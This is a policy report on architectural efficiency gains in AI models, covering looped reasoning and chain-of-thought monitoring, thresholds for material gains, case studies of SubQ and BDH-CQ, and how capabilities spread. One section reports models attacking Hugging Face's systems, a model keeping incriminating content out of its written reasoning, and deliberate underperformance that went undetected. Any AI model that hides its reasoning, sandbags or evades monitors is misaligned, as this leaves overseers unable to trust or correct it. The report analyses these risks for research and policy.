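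The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is weaker. The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny it. Pachocki promised to share more detail about the architecture later, and a week after the report Raschka still treated Astra's use of recurrent depth as a rumour. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports at third hand that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

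No frontier developer has announced a model based on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the Tiny Recursive Model, Titans or Hope. Developers of closed models often keep their architectures secret, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that they don't use these designs.

### What reviewers can still read

Reviewers read a model's chain of thought to catch misconduct. According to Hashim, OpenAI has said it found misaligned behaviour this way while training a model. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways to work out what had happened. A looped model can do some of its reasoning in vectors of thousands of numbers, which nobody can yet read reliably.

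Pachocki's defence was that Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth, meaning the number of steps it can take before it has to write something. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with a four-layer network that runs its two middle layers three times. Each token passes through eight layers, so the network can hide no more steps than an ordinary eight-layer network. Even with 32 passes, Geiping and colleagues' model reaches only 132 layers, compared with Astral Codex Ten's figure of around 100 for ordinary frontier models.

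Critics worry more about how companies will extend the technique than about Astra itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, wasn't sure that Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now massively increase the number of loops and destroy the ability to monitor (Infobae, *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos*, 2026). Others feared that rival companies would copy the technique and take it further.

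For now, developers have practical reasons not to make models reason in hidden states. Each extra pass through a model's layers uses computation that could go into writing more reasoning tokens, and the measured benefits level off after a few passes. Models also learn to reason in writing partly from human examples, and no such examples exist for reasoning in vectors. A better training method could remove some of these obstacles, but outsiders might not know if a developer had one.

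Carrying hidden results from one token to the next would be a bigger change than adding a few loops. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use only lower layers' results from earlier tokens, so a chain of reasoning longer than the number of layers has to pass through written text. Geiping and colleagues' model can start each token from the final hidden state of the previous one, which saved one or two passes per token. This link lets the hidden chain grow as long as the output, even if the number of passes per token is capped.

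The usual reply is that written reasoning was never a full record. Every model does some reasoning that it doesn't write down, and Infobae notes that few researchers take the text as a direct account of how a model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It also reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without being caught.

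The overview doesn't cover whether architecture contributed to the decline. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributed it to greater intelligence, not "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. Outsiders can't check this because they have no version of Astra without the reported loops for comparison.

The reply is correct, but it is a weak reason to give up written reasoning. Even an incomplete record has helped expose real misconduct, and Korbak wrote that there is currently no good substitute for monitoring it.

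### Whether an earlier evaluation still applies

A looped model's abilities can vary greatly with the number of passes it makes. On the challenge set of the ARC science questions (unrelated to ARC-AGI), Geiping and colleagues' model scored 23% with four passes, no better than guessing, and 38% with 32. An evaluator therefore needs to record the number of passes and test the highest number that users or the developer can choose. The benefit of extra passes levels off, so a test with many passes should still be a fair guide to performance with somewhat more.

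If a model's memory resets after each conversation, every conversation starts from the model that was tested. Its behaviour may still change late in a long conversation, after the memory has absorbed a lot of text, and an evaluation made up of short questions would miss that. Ordinary models can also behave differently after a long input, so this is a reason for longer tests more than for a new kind of test.

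If changes to a model's parameters persist between conversations, the model in use is no longer the one evaluators tested. Two customers who began with identical copies could have different models after a month. Further training can damage abilities it wasn't meant to affect. For example, training hybrid models on step-by-step reasoning harmed their long-range recall, and further training could likewise weaken a model's safety training. A developer could save copies of the parameters as they change, repeat the important tests on them at intervals, and return to an earlier copy if the results got worse. That is manageable for one shared model, but testing a separate version for every customer would be far more expensive.

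## Deciding whether a claimed improvement is material

Most of the designs described so far came with a claimed gain, from 1.25× for attention residuals to 7× or more for a mixture of experts. Regulators and developers can't investigate every such claim in depth, so they need a way to pick out the material ones. An improvement is material if it is large, general and well tested enough to change what a model can do, who can build it or whether a rule covers it. The six questions below are based on the measurement problems already described and are not an official test.

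### Six questions to ask about a claim

1. How large is the gain for the whole model? Some claims cover only one component, such as attention, or only the cost of running a model. The figure that matters for training is the compute-equivalent gain over the best design already in use.
2. Does the gain hold at larger scale? The developer should test at least three sizes and report the gain at each. A design whose gain rises from 1.3 to 1.6 to 2.0 as compute grows deserves more attention than one with a steady gain of 2.
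3. Is the gain general? A design can help with one kind of task and do little for another, as looping did for mathematics and everyday knowledge.
4. Was the baseline strong? Both designs need the same training text and equally careful tuning. One bad setting cost the LSTM in an earlier example the equivalent of eight times its compute.
5. Has an outsider reproduced the gain? Running the developer's finished model can confirm its score. To confirm the gain, an outsider has to train both designs, which takes the full recipe as well as the compute.
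6. What would the gain change? It could give models a new ability, let more organisations afford an existing one, or take a model below a legal threshold. A gain that appears only at large scale may not widen access, because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, it mainly benefits developers with the most compute.

Asking the last question first saves time, because a claim that would change nothing even if true needs no further checking. A claim that could matter but lacks evidence on scale or reproduction is unresolved rather than immaterial, and someone should return to it when better evidence appears.

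### Where to draw a numerical line

One way to judge a gain is to convert it into years of ordinary progress. If ordinary progress multiplies efficiency by r each year, a G-fold gain equals ln G / ln r years. The table applies this to three of the yearly rates discussed earlier.

| Ordinary yearly rate | Gain of 1.3× | Gain of 3× | Gain of 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× (published recipes alone, small models) | 15 months | 5 years | 11 years |
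| 3× (all pre-training progress, 2012–2023) | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess for all training) | 6 weeks | 6 months | 1 year |

The first row comes closest to a rate for architecture alone, though it also includes optimisers and training schedules. The other two rows include better data, so they are a harder standard for a new architecture to meet. A 10× gain equals at least a year of progress at all three rates, so a credible claim of that size deserves a full review. At the two faster rates, a rival without the new design would match a 1.3× gain within about three months.

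A reasonable threshold for calling an architectural change material is 3×. When Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time, no change produced a 2× gain. The measured gains from hyper-connections, attention residuals and hybrid attention were also below 2×. With a 2× threshold, small measurement errors would put many ordinary changes above it. A 3× threshold leaves more room for error, and both the original transformer and current mixtures of experts would still meet it. A 10× threshold could miss a mixture of experts, whose measured gain was about 7× in Ant Group's largest test.

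Whether an efficiency gain changes a model's legal coverage depends on how close the model is to the compute threshold, so no fixed factor can define a material gain. If the threshold is T, a gain of G takes a model out of scope when the old design would have needed between T and G × T of training compute. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a 1.3× gain affects only models that would have needed between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while a 10× gain affects those that would have needed between 10^25 and 10^26. For a developer planning a model in the narrower range, even a 1.3× gain is material.

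Small gains also accumulate. Five independent gains of 1.3× multiply to 3.7× (1.3^5), so a developer that assessed each change separately would judge all five immaterial and miss a material total. In practice, gains usually overlap. If these five overlapped as much as the ones Gundlach and colleagues combined, the total would be between 1.3× and 2.4×.

The developer therefore has to measure the total gain directly, by comparing the complete current design with the last one it assessed in full. It should keep that earlier design as the reference until the total passes 3×. If the reference were updated every year, a developer that made two independent gains of 1.3× a year would never reach 3×, although its total after three years would be 4.8×. A single generation can also come close to 3×, as Moonshot put Kimi K3's gain over its predecessor at about 2.5×, including the effect of better data.

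### Subquadratic's linear-cost attention

Subquadratic, a Miami startup, launched a model called SubQ in May 2026 and said it could read 12 million tokens at once. Each token in SubQ attends only to selected earlier tokens, as in DeepSeek's sparse attention. In DeepSeek's method, the computation for selecting those tokens still grows with the square of the input length. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) claims that the computation for SubQ's attention grows only in proportion to input length. The business site Verdict noted that nobody had verified this for the selection step.

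The company hired Appen, a firm that evaluates AI models, to test the claim. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) compared SubQ's attention with FlashAttention-2, which runs full attention. When the text grew eightfold, from 128,000 to about a million tokens, FlashAttention-2 took 67 times as long and SubQ's attention took 7.95 times as long. This is good evidence that the running time of SubQ's attention grows linearly up to a million tokens, if the timing included the selection step. A quadratic selection step that took 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens would have made the total grow about 8.6-fold. Appen had the source code for the speed tests but never the model's parameters, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère*.

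At a million tokens, SubQ's attention was 56 times as fast as full attention and took one sixty-third of the operations. Computation for the whole model falls by less, because the other parts need as much as before. For a network with a vector width of 8,192, the ratio of attention to other computation given earlier implies that total computation would fall by a factor of about 13 at a million tokens and 2.4 at 128,000. At the shorter lengths common in pre-training, there would be almost no saving, so the design would do little to bring a model below a training-compute threshold.

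Subquadratic claims a much larger difference in cost. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* reports that, by the company's account, one long-context test cost about $2,600 on Anthropic's top model and $8 on SubQ, a ratio of about 325. But Anthropic's models read at most a million tokens, according to *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026). At that length, the new attention could explain only a small part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from model size and pricing.

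Full attention is also a weak baseline, since developers already use designs that need less computation for long texts. Appen's operation counts imply that each token in SubQ attends to roughly 8,000 to 17,000 others, compared with 2,048 in DeepSeek's design. Suppose, as before, that DeepSeek's indexer uses 1% as much computation to score a token as full attention uses to attend to it. For texts of up to about 1.3 million tokens, DeepSeek's design would then need less computation than the version of SubQ that Appen tested. SubQ would need less only for longer texts. This estimate is rough, but it shows why a regulator would learn more from a test against DeepSeek's attention than from the 56× figure.

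In June, Subquadratic disclosed that it had built SubQ 1.1 Small by taking an existing open-weight model, replacing its attention, and training the result on about a trillion more tokens. The practice is common, and DeepSeek also changed the attention of a finished model. But it means that SubQ's good scores in science and programming may come largely from the original model. The published table compares SubQ with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it can't show how much the new attention contributed. A better baseline would be the original model with its old attention, trained on the same additional tokens.

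Appen's second test covered quality. The simplest task was to find one fact hidden in a long text. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports that the model succeeded every time at 1 and 2 million tokens. At 6 and 12 million tokens the score was 98% (49 out of 50), but that result came from a different "nano" version. Subquadratic's announcement lists all four results under SubQ 1.1 Small.

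In the May test, accuracy fell to 68% on a harder retrieval task with 128,000 tokens and eight keys. Appen considered this normal for any architecture, but it didn't run a full-attention model for comparison. The June model averaged 99.12% on the 13 tasks in that series. If the average gives each task equal weight, the model scored at least 88% on every task, so it had largely overcome the problem.

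In December, Subquadratic released a successor, Savant, which reads up to 4 million tokens. Whedon told Dotson that he wanted customers to get used to that length before the company moved to 12 million. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Savant takes 10.28 seconds to start answering after a million tokens and 45 seconds after 4 million. Four times the text makes the wait 4.4 times as long, which is close to linear growth. Purely quadratic growth would make it 16 times as long. Outsiders can check this because Subquadratic offers public access at $0.10 per million input tokens, according to its *Efficiency is Intelligence*.

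Subquadratic's gain is probably material for the cost of running models on very long texts, and it could make some work on whole archives or large codebases affordable for smaller organisations. Any gain in training compute is unproven and likely to be small. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters in June that the company might have built something useful but hadn't shown that it had solved the quadratic bottleneck. The later timing figures weaken that objection, but they come from the company itself.

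### Pathway's BDH-CQ

BDH-CQ, the 150-million-parameter puzzle-solving model mentioned earlier, comes from the company Pathway. It reads a puzzle's example grids into a recurrent memory before it starts its hidden loops, and its parameters don't change. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) report in *BDH-CQ* that it solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles (29.5%), with two attempts at each.

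Pathway bases its efficiency claim on cost. Engdahl and colleagues multiply 0.85 seconds of chip time per puzzle by a price of $3 an hour, which gives $0.0007 per puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% at low effort and cost $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times as much. OpenAI then cut its price by 80%, which lowered the ratio to 11 without any change to either model. The ratio compares Pathway's hardware cost with OpenAI's selling price, which may include a profit. Another part of the paper gives $0.00265 per puzzle for the same score of 118, which would reduce the ratio to 3.

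Pathway (2026) acknowledges that BDH-CQ specialises in visual puzzles, while the commercial models are general-purpose. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary transformer built for the same puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes one with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the same public set. Training it and generating the answers took a little over four hours on one H100 chip. A faster version scored about 44% with 12 minutes of training and five minutes of evaluation. It averaged 0.75 seconds for each of the 400 puzzles, slightly less than BDH-CQ needs, and scored much higher than BDH-CQ. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar result from another small transformer, and the 67 cents includes training.

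Neither comparison is quite fair to BDH-CQ, because both transformers trained on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not on the answers. BDH-CQ didn't train on those pairs, so it can attempt a new puzzle without further training, which is an advantage over these transformers and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Testing whether this advantage comes from the architecture would require training a transformer of the same size on BDH-CQ's training puzzles. This check matters because ARC Prize found that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's unusual architecture added little over an ordinary transformer.

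The evidence on generality is narrow, and the model's abilities were uneven even within grid puzzles. It sorted up to five coloured bars almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 answers right. Engdahl and colleagues say early experiments confirm that the architecture scales normally from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but give no data.

The outside checks are also less independent than Live Science suggests. It says that Richard Zhong of New York University and Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper, independently verified the result. But Zhong is a co-author of the BDH-CQ paper, and Startups Magazine's *Pathway secures $10M to advance the development of Live AI* reports that Kaiser was Pathway's first backer. The audit described in the BDH-CQ paper tested the finished system without access to its parameters, so it supports the score but not the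 claim that the architecture improved it. Outsiders can't repeat the training because Pathway keeps the recipe secret.

The score also comes from public puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports leading scores only on sets it hasn't published, to reduce the risk that models have been fitted to the test. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, scored lower on unpublished puzzles.

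BDH-CQ's gain is not material on present evidence. Other small models already solve more of these puzzles, and the result would not let more developers build a general-purpose model or bring such a model below a threshold. Pathway plans a language model based on the same architecture. The claim will be worth reassessing if Pathway publishes results comparing that model with a transformer trained on the same text.

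### Reporting noise and missing a real change

A loose test sends many immaterial claims to a regulator. Suppose developers make 100 claims a year, of which 5 are material. A loose test passes all 5 along with 30 others, so six out of seven reviews are of immaterial claims. A strict test passes 4 material claims and 5 others. It requires 26 fewer reviews but misses one material claim, so it is the better test only if missing that claim would do less harm than conducting 26 more reviews.

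If a review means two weeks of reading by one expert, 26 of them take a year of one person's time. Missing something as important as the transformer would be far worse than spending that time, so the first check should be loose. Training both designs at scale is much more expensive, so a regulator should reserve it for claims that pass the review. But if too many reports are empty, reviewers may stop reading carefully. Long-context claims already have a mixed record. Clubic gives the example of Magic.dev, which raised about €430 million in 2024 on promises similar to Subquadratic's, without an independent audit or published results at the promised scale.

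The transformer shows how a major change can look minor in a small test. In 2017 its basic version did worse than its rivals on English-to-French translation, and its advantage in language modelling was smaller at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues report a 7.9× gain over the LSTM, but the exponents they fitted imply that a test with a hundredth of the compute would have shown a gain of only about 1.3×. This extrapolates below the range they fitted, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, a reviewer who saw only the smaller test could reasonably have dismissed the design.

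A reviewer who finds a gain immaterial should state the largest amount of compute at which anyone has tested the design, and should reopen the case when a developer trains it with ten times as much. If the gain grows with compute as fast as the transformer's did, that tenfold increase would raise it from 1.3× to 3.2×, which is above the threshold for materiality.

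## Estimating how an efficiency gain shifts risk

Once a gain looks material, the next job is to estimate what it does to risk. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that each actor can reach a higher level with the budget it already has. They write the model as two conversions:

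p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute. The price of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, determines the performance p that those operations produce. A better architecture improves f_a.

Suppose a leading developer can afford 10^26 FLOP, a mid-sized company 10^25 and a university group 10^23. Capability X takes 10^26 FLOP on the old design, so only the leader has it. Someone then publishes a design that is 10× more efficient. The company can now build X, which is the access effect. The leader's 10^26 FLOP are now equivalent to 10^27 on the old design. If capability Y would have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP on the old design, the leader can build Y as soon as the company can build X. The university group has the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP and can build neither.

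### Who meets a dangerous capability first

Large developers usually reach new capabilities first, because they have the most compute and every published gain also improves their own models. Pilz and colleagues expect the same for dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If they are right, governments can find most new dangers by testing the models of a few companies.

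Some dangerous capabilities may need little compute. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A similar tool for designing proteins could come from a biology laboratory that no AI regulator is watching. A leading AI developer can also release a model with a dangerous capability that its tests missed and users later discover.

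A leader's advantage can disappear when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute now barely improves the leader's accuracy, while efficiency gains still help smaller actors catch up.

Pilz and colleagues' basic model also assumes that everyone gets an efficiency gain at the same time. They expect gains that a company keeps to itself to favour the leaders, who employ the most researchers. But a new architecture could also favour a smaller company. If the mid-sized company in the example kept its 10× design secret, it would catch up with the leader, and a regulator who watched only the largest training runs would not notice.

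### How long a smaller actor has to wait

Suppose a leader has just reached a capability, and another actor has 1/R of the leader's training budget. If the cost of the capability falls by a factor of r each year, the smaller actor has to wait t years:

t = ln R / ln r

For an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget, the wait is 6.3 years at a yearly gain of 3× and 3.9 years at 6×. Ho and colleagues estimated these rates in 2024 and 2025. Neither rate includes cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or grew 1.41× a year. The lower half of the table uses each efficiency rate multiplied by 1.41.

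| Yearly fall in cost | Leader has 10× the budget | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (methods only) | 2.1 years | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6× (methods only) | 1.3 years | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 4.2× (3× and cheaper hardware) | 1.6 years | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 8.5× (6× and cheaper hardware) | 1.1 years | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The formula also gives the effect of a single new architecture. If efficiency ordinarily improves 3× a year, a published gain of 3× takes a year off the smaller actor's wait for any capability the leader already has. For a capability that nobody has yet, it brings both actors' dates forward by a year, so the interval between them is still 6.3 years. The interval grows to 7.3 years if the leader keeps the gain secret, and shrinks to 5.3 years if only the smaller actor has it. An assessor therefore needs to know who has the new design as well as how large the gain is.

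That interval is the time available to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find. It gets shorter if a developer takes months to discover what its model can do or to tell anyone.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes fixed budgets, but in Pilz and colleagues' figures, large developers doubled their training spending about every two years. If a small actor's budget stays the same, a leader that starts with 1,000 times that budget has 4,000 times as much after four years. If efficiency improves 3× a year, the small actor then has to wait 7.5 years for a capability the leader has just reached.

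Secrecy lengthens the wait, by two years if a small actor's methods are always two years behind the leader's. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that advances in these areas now spread mainly when employees change companies. The designs described in the earlier sections depend less on such moves to spread, because Chinese companies published many of them in full.

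Distillation shortens the time an actor with a smaller budget needs to catch up. MIRI's central estimate of catch-up progress, which includes distilled models, is 20× a year. At that rate, an actor with a thousandth of the budget would catch up in 2.3 years.

Small actors may also miss much of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues find that developers who kept increasing their compute saw efficiency gains in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers saw progress closer to that of hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a developer has enough compute to exploit it. Forethought's figure for progress at constant compute was a doubling about every 13 months. At that rate, the actor with a thousandth of the budget would wait almost 11 years for efficiency gains to make up the difference.

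Researchers disagree about how much gains depend on scale. Ho and colleagues (2024) also tried models in which progress changed the scaling exponents, and found the effect negligible. But they used many developers' published results, which makes a change in exponents hard to detect. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is better because they trained both designs themselves, but it covers only small models.

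For an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget, reasonable assumptions therefore give a range of about two to eleven years. All these figures apply to an actor that trains its own model.

### The lag of open-weight models

Most small actors don't need to train a model, because they can download one. Once a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone with the hardware to run it can use it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore often a better guide to how soon a capability will spread than an estimate of when small actors could train their own.

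Epoch AI measured this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was six months under a stricter test that required the open-weight model to score higher. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

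Epoch AI also lists estimates of training compute, which can be used to check the formula. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 150.0. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as much, and scored 148.2 less than six months later. For a ratio of 11, the formula predicts a wait of 2.2 years if methods improve by 3× a year, and 1.4 years if they improve by 6×. Methods would have to improve by about 130× a year to close the gap in six months on their own.

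That is hard to believe, so other things must explain most of the difference. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and some leaders use compute wastefully. Grok 4, for example, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP but scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Distillation and tuning for well-known benchmarks probably help followers. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and that closed developers don't always release their best models. Both facts suggest that the true lag is longer than four months.

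Other measurements of the gap agree on the order of magnitude. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a range of four to eight months, based on outside data. Interconnects finds a gap of roughly three to seven months since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but criticizes such comparisons for running models in very simple software, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because they may run open-weight models through outside hosting companies whose versions perform worse.

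AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, also measures the lag for one dangerous ability, hacking, using 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that the next version, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months.

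When the leading models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder reports that in a joint test by the two institutes, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The outlet suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If that is right, a model trained on another model's outputs can score well on general tests and still lack the hardest skills.

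An assessor should therefore expect a new general capability to be available for download within about four to eight months after it first appears, though the most difficult hacking capabilities may take longer. The formula's longer waits apply when every developer able to build a capability keeps it closed, and even then theft would remove the wait.

### The price of a fixed capability

The falling price of running models may offer another check, though published estimates of the fall vary widely. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached fixed scores on six benchmarks. The price fell by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the score, and by 40× a year for matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions. The fastest falls were recent, so Epoch AI was unsure that they would last.

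*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the cost of running a whole benchmark. Reasoning models write far more tokens per question, so an answer can become more expensive even as each token gets cheaper. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate technical progress, the paper looked only at open-weight models, which many companies compete to host at low margins, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about 3× a year from better methods, which include better data and distillation as well as architecture.

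*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the slowest estimate, based on 21,024 listed prices and a capability score for each model. In the November revision, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared in the data. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026. Removing six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data reduced the estimated fall to about 29% a year, with an interval that included zero.

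| Estimate | Yearly fall | What is priced |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 9× to 900× | Tokens from a model with a fixed score |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 13× | Completing tasks |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5× to 10× | Running a benchmark at a fixed score |
| Zhu | 1.7× | Listed tokens at equal capability |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Zhu estimates prices across the whole market, while the others follow the cheapest model that is good enough. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two capability levels, and those prices fell by only 1.6× and 2.3× a year. The choice of capability level probably explains more of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31× a year for the highest range of scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

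The 13× figure comes from a September 2026 study by Emberson and Roodman, which also measured the cost of completing tasks. Zhu's own data on completed tasks don't establish any decline, but they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study, so they can't refute the 13× figure.

For a dangerous capability, the relevant price is the lowest at which anyone can complete the task, and the task-based estimates come closest to measuring it. If an attack costs $10,000 with today's models, a year later it would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at Gundlach and colleagues' rates, $770 at a 13× annual price decline, and $6,000 at Zhu's main rate. An assessor worried about underestimating the risk should plan for the lower prices and revise the estimate whenever a cheap new model appears, because most of the price decline happens then.

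### Cheaper training and cheaper use

More efficient training lets more organisations make a model, while more efficient inference lets people do more with a model that already exists. Mixture-of-experts architectures improve the efficiency of both, and new attention designs save mostly on inference.

Cheaper inference lets people run more copies of a model. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the data centres now being built could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. An attacker can use copies to try the same attack many times. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, $8,500 would pay for 100 attempts. If each had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be about 10%. If a new design cut the price tenfold without changing the model's ability, the same money would pay for 1,000 attempts and the chance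 would rise to about 63%. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model lacks a necessary skill, every attempt will fail.

Cheaper inference also makes longer tasks affordable. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in its simulated attacks. It estimates that this costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the developers' listed prices. However, DeepSeek's model did not get as far into the attack as the more expensive models.

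Running a model on a private machine removes the developer's control. A company that offers a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them and ban users. AISI points out that none of these measures work on a downloaded copy, and that users can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of leading models within a year.

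Some efficient designs don't make private use easier. A mixture of experts, for example, needs memory even for its unused experts. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would still take up 1,400 GB, which requires 18 H100 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware, though many could rent it briefly. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies check who their customers are and watch for suspicious use. This would still catch some users of models that large, but not someone running a small dense model on a desktop computer. When an assessor estimates the risk from a new design, the memory a capable model needs can therefore matter more than its FLOP.

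### When developers spend the savings

A developer who needs only a third of the compute to train a given model can save the rest or use the full amount to train a better model. Economists call it rebound when people respond to higher efficiency by using more. Pilz and colleagues' performance effect depends on developers choosing to train the better model, and recent evidence suggests they usually do.

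In Zhu's data, the average listed price rose by about 7% a year, so all of the fall in quality-adjusted prices came from more capable models at similar prices. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, but the cost of running the leading models rose by 3× to 18× a year because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI. On GPQA-Diamond, progress was only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost constant.

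Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, and that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Efficiency gains may not have caused this growth, because the models also became more useful. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that use also rises because harder tasks often need more steps, so models that can do them write longer outputs.

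A risk estimate should therefore allow for a more efficient design making the leading models more capable, not just cheaper. Suppose a developer has 10^26 FLOP of compute and adopts a design with a 3× efficiency gain. Unless the developer has committed to a smaller run, the assessor should expect a model with effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and test for dangers that might appear at that level.

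### DeepSeek and export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek-V3's low training compute led many people to ask whether these limits still work. One view is that they have failed, because Chinese developers make up for missing chips with better model designs. The opposing view is that compute still determines who leads, since the best US models remain ahead and US companies can use DeepSeek's published methods on far more chips.

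The open-weight lag supports parts of both. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.5 on Epoch AI's index with about a sixteenth of GPT-5's estimated compute, less than four months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. So limits that allow training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's don't keep a general capability out of reach for long. Efficiency gains also weaken any fixed limit over time. If a chip shortage limits developers to 10^25 FLOP per run and efficiency improves 3× a year, then within two years they can do with that compute what would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP today.

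However, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were still an average of 8 points behind in early 2026. Measured in months, the gap was slightly larger than in Epoch AI's previous estimate. The gap doesn't show what the export controls achieved, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would be without them. DeepSeek's training run doesn't show what a complete ban would do either, because it used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 US rules.

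Gundlach and colleagues' study of scale gives another reason to think that compute matters. If the benefits of the most valuable designs appear only in large training runs, developers with few chips will find those designs harder to discover as well as to use. However, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ant Group developed or improved several of the most efficient designs now in use with much less compute than the US leaders had. A shortage of chips may even have encouraged them to look for more efficient designs.

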